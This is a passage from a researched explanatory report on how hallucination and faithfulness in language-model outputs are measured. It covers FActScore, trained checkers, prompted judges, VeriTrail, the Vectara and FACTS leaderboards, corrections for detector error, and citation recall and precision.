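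f(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*K* supports *a*]

where the sum is over the facts *a*, and the bracketed term is 1 if *K* supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over all the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions.

In the original study, people checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia, and the version of ChatGPT available then scored 58.3%. The models had not been given the Wikipedia pages, so the scores measured factual accuracy according to Wikipedia. The same formula measures faithfulness to a source when *K* is the text the model was given.

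To automate the check, one language model splits the response into facts and a search retrieves passages relevant to each. A second model is then given the passages, the fact and the words "True or False?", and the software compares the probabilities that model assigns to the two answers. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% in the overall score for the best version on each of the three systems they studied, but errors in individual verdicts can cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts ten facts out of a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others, the score is exactly right, although a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so the score it produced for its own responses was 65.1% instead of 58.3%.

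The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the reference text supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the reference text does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Output C violates the first assumption.

Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. A poor splitter might turn output A into "The drug did not reduce mortality" and "The finding concerned older patients". The report doesn't entail the first statement without its qualifier, so a strict judge would give this correct quotation 50%. Output B, split the same way, becomes "The drug reduced mortality" and "The finding concerned older patients", and also scores 50%. The score can distinguish a correct quotation from its opposite only if the splitter keeps "in older patients" attached to the finding.

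### Small trained checkers

A response can contain dozens of facts, and checking each one with a large model takes a lot of compute. AlignScore, released in 2023, uses a model with only 355 million parameters. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences, then estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence. The score is the average of each output sentence's highest probability, as in SummaC, but each chunk holds many source sentences, so AlignScore can use evidence from several of them at once.

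AlignScore can be unreliable on details, even though its training data came from seven kinds of language task, including paraphrase detection and question answering. Given a source that puts the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 feet, it scored a correct claim at 0.98, but the score fell to 0.02 when Wang and colleagues removed the comma from "2,000". Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in another claim left the score at 0.97. Wang and colleagues trained a replacement on about a tenth as much data, with added examples of altered names and numbers, and it got both cases right.

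*MiniCheck* (2024) concentrated on claims that combine several facts. It takes a document and a sentence and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as supported. It has no category for contradictions, so B and D get the same label. One of its examples is a sentence summarising a broadcast, according to which some airlines claim to have no control over the weather or labour problems, and experts disagree on both. The expert in the transcript disagreed about labour but said of the weather, "I understand." The sentence is therefore wrong on one of its four points, and a checker has to combine two speakers' remarks to find the error.

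Examples that require combining sentences to check a claim are rare in ordinary training data, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document that included both. Removing one of the two sentences usually left a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 existing ones, came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

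*MiniCheck* also tested whether splitting sentences into atomic facts helps. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of the best small model by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own, such as by replacing pronouns with names, did not help either, though the researchers still expect it to matter when software has to search for the evidence. Splitting also shows which part of a sentence is wrong, which a single score for the sentence can't do.

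### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the source, the claim and a set of instructions, and writes a verdict. It needs no special training, and its output changes with the prompt. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores summaries with G-Eval, which has the model write out its reasoning before giving a score. The paper also uses GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in each summary. In one dialogue, Robert offers to collect balloons and tells Pam to text him the shop's address, but a summary describes Robert as "providing the address". A judge that marks spans can flag only that phrase. *FaithLens* (2025) returns a verdict and a written explanation.

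The prompt also determines how much support a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson used a long prompt that required the model to settle on one reading of the claim, quote the relevant sentences, sort them into conflicting, debatable and clear evidence, and only then decide, without using outside knowledge. They compared it with a short prompt for judging whether the statement was true or false given the context. On a set of claims about news articles, their method caught 90% of the unsupported claims with the long prompt and 43% with the short one. However, it accepted more of the supported claims with the short prompt, 94% against 81%.

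Such judges would probably disagree about output C. Many readers would say it passes the "according to" test, which FaithLens uses, but it fails the stricter standard in Metropolitansky and Larson's long prompt. Tanaka and colleagues call cases like this "paraphrase errors", meaning that rewording has shifted the meaning without contradicting the source or adding anything new. In their example, a source suggests that Pakistan may lose preferential treatment from the United States, and a summary turns the suggestion into a warning. They count a paraphrase error as unfaithful but not as a hallucination, so C could fail their faithfulness test and pass their hallucination test.

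A judge can still infer details that the source doesn't state, even when its prompt is detailed. Metropolitansky and Larson's judge accepted the claim that a character in a novel was eager to see "her husband Harry" when the text said only that she was looking forward to a reunion with Harry. It accepted that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine when the evidence showed only that member states had. It also accepted that Nvidia works with other "tech giants", although the articles never called the other companies that. Because this last claim is true, the judge's reliance on outside knowledge is easy to overlook.

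*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared 12 general-purpose models with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The strongest general-purpose models, given a few worked examples in their prompts, outperformed the others, and MiniCheck did much worse on claims that required several steps of reasoning. *GauntletScore* (2026), which draws on work with trained checkers and on panels of judges, matches the best published checkers on a standard benchmark.

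### Long sources and missing evidence

Any method that takes the best score from many passages becomes less reliable as the source gets longer, because each passage is another chance for a false match. A book of 118,000 tokens makes about 337 chunks of the size that AlignScore uses. If each chunk independently had a 1% chance of seeming to support an invented claim, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Real errors are not independent, so this overstates the risk, but a threshold that works for a news article may still be too low for a novel.

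A model can miss most unsupported claims even when it is given the whole book at once. When Metropolitansky and Larson tested GPT-4.1 Mini this way, it accepted 99% of the supported claims but caught only 18% of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy was still about 87% because most of the claims were supported. Its balanced accuracy, a fairer measure because it gives the two groups equal weight, was 58%.

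Selecting evidence first makes the judge's task easier but can remove context. A document about Nike had the heading "NORTH AMERICA" several lines above a statement that unit sales of clothing had fallen in the region. Metropolitansky and Larson's system selected the statement without the heading, and the judge rejected a correct claim about North America because the evidence did not name the region.

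False claims are harder still to check when the source contains nothing about them. In one example from Min and colleagues, the search engine Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Wikipedia's page on Faye does not mention the film, nor does the film's page mention her. No sentence refutes the claim, so a checker has to read both pages and infer from the lack of any mention that it is unsupported. Seven of the 30 Perplexity errors that Min and colleagues examined were of this type.

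Checkers can also go wrong when a source doesn't mention a claim. Their annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's page did not mention it, but the newspaper's page did. The same difficulty arises when a retrieval system finds nothing, because the evidence may not exist or the search may have missed it.

### Linking false statements to the source

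Attribution systems usually link only supported statements to their evidence, so the reader has to search the whole source to find out what is wrong with an unsupported one. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose error-tolerant attribution, which links every output sentence to the smallest set of source sentences that helps a reader judge it. The table shows their categories for the generated sentence "The mayor introduced a new climate initiative earlier this week." The last column gives each category's share of the unfaithful sentences in a sample of 45 summaries.

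| Category | What the source contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The mayor announced a climate initiative on Monday | – |
| Contradiction | The mayor denied having any such plans | 11% |
| Near match | The prime minister announced a climate initiative on Monday | 36% |
| Expected span | The only sentence about the mayor concerns the budget | 36% |
| None | Nothing about the mayor or the climate | 17% |

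Contradictions are the smallest group, so a checker that rejects only contradictions could miss most of the errors in a sample like this. The "expected span" category also gives the reader a place to look when the source doesn't address a claim, as in the case of Julia Faye.

Ernst and colleagues tested whether the links save time by having four students who work on language processing check 76 summary sentences against transcripts of interviews and meetings. The documents in the collection averaged 950 words. When the linked sentences were highlighted, the average time to check a sentence fell by 30%, from 108 seconds to 76. Balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

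Trained annotators made those highlights after seeing an explanation of each known error, but a working system would have to generate its own. Poor links can make people faster but less accurate. In a smaller test with links from Gemini 2.0, checking was again faster, at 86 seconds instead of 118, but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The students found these highlights less focused, and some ran over several paragraphs.

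Automatic judges benefited more from Gemini's links. When the researchers mixed each document with nine unrelated ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku's balanced accuracy was 63% with the full text and 73% with only the sentences Gemini had selected. GPT-4o's rose from 71% to 74%. Links can also help models correct unfaithful sentences. A small Llama model fixed 3 of 20 when given the whole document and 13 when given only the sentences the annotators had linked.

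### Tracing a claim through several steps

Many systems now produce an answer in stages. To summarise a book, a model may summarise each section, combine groups of those summaries, and write a final version from the results. An error can enter at any stage, and comparing the final text with the book won't show where. Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail keeps all the intermediate texts and works backwards through them.

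Suppose a system first reduces the trial report to the note "Mortality in older patients did not change", and then writes output C from the note. VeriTrail first checks C against the note, which supports it, and then against the report, which does not fully support it. VeriTrail therefore attributes the error to the step that wrote the note. For a supported claim, the same process produces a trail of evidence back to the source.

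The search ends after *q* negative verdicts in a row. With *q* = 3 instead of 1, the method continues after a single negative verdict and may recover evidence that it missed earlier.

Testing this required data with the intermediate texts, so Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets. FABLES+ has 734 claims from the 22 book summaries, and people judged 14% not fully supported. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles, and 26% were not fully supported. The system that wrote those answers first turned the articles into a network of people, organisations and events, and produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts. The table compares VeriTrail with several alternatives, including a retrieval method that finds the passages most similar to a claim and gives them to a judge. All figures are percentages.

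| Method | Balanced accuracy, books | Balanced accuracy, news | Unsupported claims caught, books | Unsupported claims caught, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 70.8 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval and judge | 76.5 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 57.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 69.0 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 43.3 |
| AlignScore | 67.5 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
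| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full source | 60.8 | 57.6 | 31.2 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, full source | 58.2 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 29.1 |

VeriTrail and the retrieval method both used GPT-4o with the same verdict prompt, so the prompt does not explain the difference in their results. The long-context models have since had several successors, so their results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

On the books, only 44% of the claims that VeriTrail flagged with *q* = 1 were unsupported. With *q* = 3, 76% were, but the method missed more errors. An editor who needs to catch as many errors as possible would choose *q* = 1, and one with little time to check false alarms might prefer *q* = 3.

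Much of VeriTrail's advantage comes from having a language model select the evidence sentence by sentence. In a test on part of the data, the researchers kept the backward tracing but selected the evidence by similarity search instead. On the books, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) fell from 69.2 to 61.5 at best, below plain retrieval's 66.6. On the news articles, it fell from 81.2 to 77.7, still above plain retrieval's 72.2, so tracing did help there.

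Tracing also suggests which steps to fix. In the book summaries, VeriTrail attributed 47% of the unsupported claims it correctly caught to the middle stage, where the model combines section summaries, and 32% to the final stage. In the news answers, it attributed the largest share, 41%, to the reports that the system writes about groups of related people and events. Different versions of VeriTrail produced similar distributions, so the attributions are consistent, though they may not be correct.

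Checking a claim with VeriTrail cost $0.90–$2.12 using GPT-4o, depending on the dataset and the value of *q*, compared with $1.65–$2.41 for human annotation. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the cost to $0.09–$0.14, and VeriTrail still outperformed the alternatives.

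## Measuring hallucination rates and the errors of the measuring tools

A company can run a checker over thousands of a model's responses and publish the share the checker rejects as the model's hallucination rate. Two rates are comparable only if they count the same unit, cover responses of similar length and treat refusals the same way. The rate also includes the checker's own mistakes, which can make up most of it when the model rarely errs.

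### From claims to responses

Suppose each claim that a model writes has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that a response of *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of a model's claims are hallucinated and the errors are independent, the chance that a response contains at least one hallucination is 18% for ten claims and 33% for twenty. The same model therefore has a hallucination rate of 2% when measured by claim, but 18% or 33% when measured by response.

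Response rates therefore favour models that make fewer claims per response. If two models both get 2% of their claims wrong, but one makes five claims per summary and the other fifteen, their response rates are 10% and 26%. By the same formula, a response rate of 13.6% corresponds to about 1.5% of claims if each response has ten, and to 0.7% if each has twenty.

These conversions are rough because errors are seldom independent. A model that misreads one table may get five claims wrong at once. If unsupported claims always came in groups of five, only 4% of ten-claim responses would contain errors at a claim rate of 2%. The response rate is the better measure for an editor who wants to know how many summaries will need correcting, but the claim rate is fairer to models that write more.

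### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023 and launched a new version of the ranking with harder articles in November 2025. Each model gets an article and a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary. The prompt tells the model to use only the article, infer nothing, keep the tone, and stay within 20% of the original length. If the text is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply only that it is unable to summarise it.

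A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5, and the published rate is the share of summaries counted this way.

The new version has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex. The easier texts include a news article about panic attacks, and the harder ones include a passage from a chip manual about which pins control how the device starts up. Hallucination rates were higher on complex articles and generally rose with length.

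At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models trained to reason at length may have higher rates because they add inferences, which the prompt forbids, but these rates are not enough to confirm this.

The most recent hallucination rates come from copies of Vectara's table. A May 2026 snapshot on the blog of CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor, lists GPT-5.5 at 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* dates the last update of the project's code repository to 11 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since then.

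Rates from the old and new versions of the leaderboard are not comparable, because the new version uses harder articles and a different detector. Ant Group's Finix had a hallucination rate of 0.6% in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), which used the earlier articles and HHEM-2.1, and 1.8% in the new version, which uses the commercial HHEM-2.3.

Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate. Vectara reports them separately through an answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any with an answer rate below 95%. If a model refuses 50 of 1,000 articles and the detector flags 30 of the other 950 summaries, the hallucination rate is 3.2%. If the refused articles were the hardest, and the model would have hallucinated on 15 of them, summarising all 1,000 articles would have raised the rate to 4.5%.

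Vectara also sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and the launch post ends by offering both. The company has a reason to build a good detector, but it also gains if customers see hallucination as a serious problem. It keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the test.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark for the same property uses several judges and treats evasive answers differently. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts written by people, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. In one prompt, a user who has read about robots that clean skyscraper windows asks how they work and what they mean for the people who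 do that job now.

A response passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges and averaged their scores, because models tend to favour their own output. On average, these judges rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses.

The judges also check whether the response answers the request. A model asked for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might write that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The company's report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives no reasons. FACTS Grounding counts such answers as inaccurate. In the example of the 1,000 articles, counting the 50 refusals as failures would raise the failure rate from 3.2% to 8%.

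Disqualifying evasive answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter probably misses many evasive answers. The individual judges appear to have overlooked between 63% and 81% of them when tested against human labels, and the original version disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, holds the private half of the prompts and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 table with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were too close to rank, since each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored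 62.1% and OpenAI's older o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the FACTS prompts but on only 13.6% of Vectara's articles. The two figures are compatible because FACTS requires long responses to varied requests, fails a response for a single unsupported claim or for evasion, and uses different judges. Neither figure is the model's general hallucination rate.

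### Guessing without a source

Some published "hallucination rates" have nothing to do with a source. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without supplying a document. Its main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and, as CodingFleet notes, gives no penalty for "I don't know". Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrong among all those it did not answer correctly:

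rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50%. Another that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers. The first model's 50% describes how often it guesses when it does not know the answer. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong, since only 10 of the 90 were, or that it misreports half of the documents it summarises.

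Models in the same family can also differ widely in knowledge while being about equally faithful to a source. On the FACTS suite's test of trivia questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7%, but their scores on a separate test of staying within a document were almost the same.

### How well detectors agree with people

Any rate from an automatic detector needs to be compared with human judgement. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for difficult cases. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, and they started with summaries from the company's earlier leaderboard, written by ten models from eight families. Five detectors checked the summaries: two entailment classifiers from Google, an open version of HHEM, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as prompted judges. The researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven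 of the ten summaries, then removed passages with faults such as stray advertisements, which left 660 summaries.

Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked suspect spans and explained each choice. They used four labels:

- **Consistent**: the passage supports the summary.
- **Benign**: the summary adds something that the passage does not support, but that is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept.
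- **Questionable**: careful readers might disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted**: the summary contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.

Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. The annotators first worked independently, then discussed their differences but did not have to agree. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was as low as 0 for some of the independent work. After discussion, it was 0.75 when summaries were divided into consistent and unwanted, but 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. The experts had missed errors that their colleagues found, so one person's labels would be a poor standard for judging a detector.

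The choice of labels also changes the ranking of the models. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three rules, and where that model ranks among the ten.

| Model | Unwanted only | Questionable added | Benign added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
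| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops three places because the worst fault in about a fifth of its summaries was a benign addition. These rates are far above the models' usual ones because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

The detectors did little better than guessing. When unwanted and questionable summaries both counted as hallucinated, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%. HHEM-2.1, which produced Vectara's rates at the time, reached 55.7%. Vectara reports in *HHEM 2.1* that its detector outperforms GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. FaithBench found the same for those two models, but the newer GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did slightly better than HHEM-2.1.

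This result is partly due to how the researchers picked the cases. When five detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two of them must be wrong, so their accuracy on such summaries is bound to be poor. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and the MiniCheck classifiers are more informative because these detectors took no part in the selection, and they still did not get above 58%. All of these detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, where most verdicts are easy. FaithBench is weak evidence of how far a leaderboard's overall rate is off, but it shows that detectors were unreliable on the borderline cases that separate similar models.

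Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) lists results on RAGTruth++, another collection of labelled responses. One method is listed only as "Vectara", with no version number. Every response it flagged was hallucinated (100% precision), but it caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated responses (its recall). A competing method, RT4CHART, caught 71.8% with 84.5% precision.

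Vectara's researchers have tried to improve agreement by giving a judge examples of human decisions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a model prompted with hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' responses to the same source. If annotators noted that several models confused two people in an article, the judge can check a new summary for the same mistake. The paper reports that this substantially improves automatic evaluation, and it uses FaithJudge to rank models on summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data.

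The method suits a leaderboard because every new model gets the same articles. It can't help someone check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated. It may also work less well on new models if they make mistakes that the older ones did not.

### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Two figures describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of faithful responses that it accepts. Then

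observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its responses, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Of 1,000 responses, 50 are hallucinated and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 faithful ones. The observed rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 70% of the flagged responses are false alarms. Even a model that never hallucinated would have an observed rate of 10%.

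Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which turns 13.5% back into 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Jacovi and colleagues compared each FACTS judge with human labels, which provides real inputs for the correction. The table applies the correction to GPT-4o's responses to the public prompts, before evasive answers were disqualified.

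| Judge | Sensitivity | False alarms (1 − specificity) | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 11.3% | 20.8% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 17.2% | 28.3% | 22% |

The observed rates differ by a factor of two, but the corrected rates are nearly the same, so most of the disagreement in this case comes from how strict each judge is. The match is partly luck, though. The same calculation gives 18%, 26% and 14% on the private prompts. The human-labelled test had only about 60 ungrounded responses, so the sensitivities are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty.

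A judge's error rates also depend on its prompt, so naming the model doesn't fully describe a measurement. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each model. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded responses with one prompt and 32% with the prompt they chose. A prompt that told it to double-check its work cut this to 18%, but GPT-4o then rejected 39% of the grounded responses.

The accuracy, precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues publish for the newer judges imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 42 of 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69. If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score about 78%. GPT-5.2's 76% would then be close to a perfect model's score, and most of the 24 points it lost would be due to false alarms.

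The same error rates cannot hold for every model, though. If they did, a model whose responses were all ungrounded would still score about 42%, because the judges would wrongly accept that share, but o3 scored 36.2%. Evasive answers may account for some of the difference. Any remainder must come from the judges rejecting o3's responses more readily than those in the test set.

Vectara's launch post doesn't give the detector's recall or specificity on the new articles, but the results set a minimum for specificity. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has an observed hallucination rate of 3.3%, so the detector can wrongly flag at most 3.3% of that model's faithful summaries, assuming it flags hallucinated summaries at least as often as faithful ones. The results set no similar limit on how many hallucinated summaries it misses. If the detector had no false alarms and the 26.9% recall from RAGTruth++, an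 observed rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. That figure is only an illustration, because the data differ and the detector may too, but it shows how much the true rate depends on recall, which the leaderboard does not report.

### Models that are close together

If a detector made errors at the same rates on every model's output, it would distort the scores but keep the models in the same order. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, it would shrink every gap between models to 70% of its true size, so a true gap of two points would appear as 1.4 points.

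Small differences in a detector's error rates between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model X hallucinates in 5% of its responses and model Y in 4%. Y rephrases its sources more freely, so the detector wrongly flags 12% of Y's faithful responses but only 10% of X's. If the detector catches 80% of the hallucinated responses from each model, it flags 13.5% of X's responses overall and 14.7% of Y's, so the leaderboard would rank Y below X even though Y hallucinates less.

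With 7,700 articles, chance in the choice of articles moves a rate of 13.6% by less than one point either way. But a detector that misreads a model's style will do so on every article, so adding more would not correct the error. The margins in the FACTS table are also small because the sample is large, and they don't cover the judges' errors either. Favouritism could add to those errors, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both appear in the ranking they help produce, while Claude models no longer have a judge from their own family. If a judge raised its own score by three points, as the older judges did on average, the average of the two judges' scores would rise by about 1.5 points.

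Gaps of a point or two on either leaderboard are therefore too small to guide a choice between models. A gap like the one between 3.3% and 13.6% is harder to attribute to detector error, although differences in writing style could still explain some of it. To settle a close comparison, people would have to label a random sample of each model's responses, including some that the detector accepted, and calculate the detector's error rates separately for each model.

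### Refusals that score as faithful

Even a perfect hallucination detector would give misleading results for a model that refuses to answer too often. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and asked four models 30 questions about each version. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference and some had no answer in the text. The faithfulness score came from the unanswerable questions, and a model lost points for making up an answer.

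Each model answered under an ordinary prompt and a stricter one that told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" where appropriate and ended with "Don't make it up." Over the main set of tests, the strict prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness from 74.1% to 89.8% but lowered its score for finding stated facts from 96.4% to 90.3%. When the text filled the model's input limit, the strict prompt lowered the fact-finding score from 89% to 72%.

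In another test at full length, the researchers scattered ten facts through the text in different patterns. The table shows some of the results for ChatGPT-5-mini.

| Where the facts were | Prompt | Stated facts found | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Ordinary | 100% | 40% |
| Spread evenly | Strict | 70% | 90% |
| Clustered around the middle | Ordinary | 60% | 80% |
| Clustered around the middle | Strict | 0% | 100% |

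In the last row, the model found none of the facts but got a perfect faithfulness score. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". A program that answered "Not mentioned" to every question without reading the text would get the same two scores.

Each row of the table comes from a single quiz with about ten questions of each kind, so the exact percentages mean little. When the facts were packed even more tightly around the middle, the model scored 0% and 100% under both prompts, so the strict prompt did not cause those scores. Caution also does not always make a model miss this many facts. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2%, while the share of stated facts it found fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%. All four models were fast, inexpensive ones from 2025, so larger or newer models may behave differently.

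Faithfulness scores should therefore be reported with recall, the share of the available answers that the model gave correctly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also recommend this pairing. Vectara's answer rate helps in part because it reflects outright refusals, but it counts a vague summary as an answer. The FACTS filter is meant to catch vague answers, but a response can pass it and still leave out half of what the user needed.

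In the FACTS suite's image test, a response passes only if it covers the essential facts, which people listed in advance for each question, and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% of responses against 57.3%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 68.4%). On the combined measure, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 46.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

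## Scoring whether a quotation proves the claim it accompanies

A hallucination rate describes a model's output as a whole, but a reader who doubts one sentence needs the evidence for that sentence. Many systems therefore attach a citation or quotation to each statement. Researchers separately score whether each statement has the support it needs and whether each citation contributes to that support.

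### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the two measures now in common use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. If a statement *s* cites a set of passages *C*, and φ is 1 when the passages entail the statement and 0 otherwise, then a citation *c* is irrelevant when

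φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not prove the statement on its own and the other passages prove it without that passage. A citation counts towards precision if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. An entailment classifier computes φ.

Suppose a response makes four statements about the trial report and cites the report's three sentences by number.

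| Statement | Cites | Full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled 120 adults, two of whom withdrew because of nausea." | 1, 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients." | 1, 2 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "Death rates in older patients were unchanged." | 2 | No | 0 of 1 |
| "Nausea is a common side effect of many medicines." | None | No | – |

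Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The first statement needs both of its citations. The second statement does not need sentence 1, which gives only the enrolment.

The test for irrelevance fails when two passages support the same part of a statement. If the first statement also cited a press release giving the enrolment figure, either enrolment passage could be removed without losing support, so both would score 0 even though each supports part of the statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Their human annotators avoided it because they could answer "partially supports", a judgement that none of the models the team tried could make well. The automatic verdicts matched the human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

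Copying a source also earns high citation scores. When the researchers used the top search result as the answer and cited that result as the source, recall and precision were both 99.4%. When they used only the first two sentences of the result, both scores were 98.7%, but those sentences contained 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's responses. Citation scores, like other faithfulness scores, therefore need to be paired with a measure of completeness.

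*Wyvern* (2026) still applies the formulas to generated reports, and *InsightRAG* (2026) has a language model apply them to surveys of scientific literature. The judge in *InsightRAG* usually receives only a title, a link or similar details of the cited paper. A good score there means that the cited paper sounds relevant, which is much weaker than evidence that its text proves the claim.

### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

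*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, which is to let a clinician check every claim from the quotation beside it without opening another document. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A third of the questions ask for a stated fact, a third describe an invented patient, and a third concern how to discuss the options with a patient.

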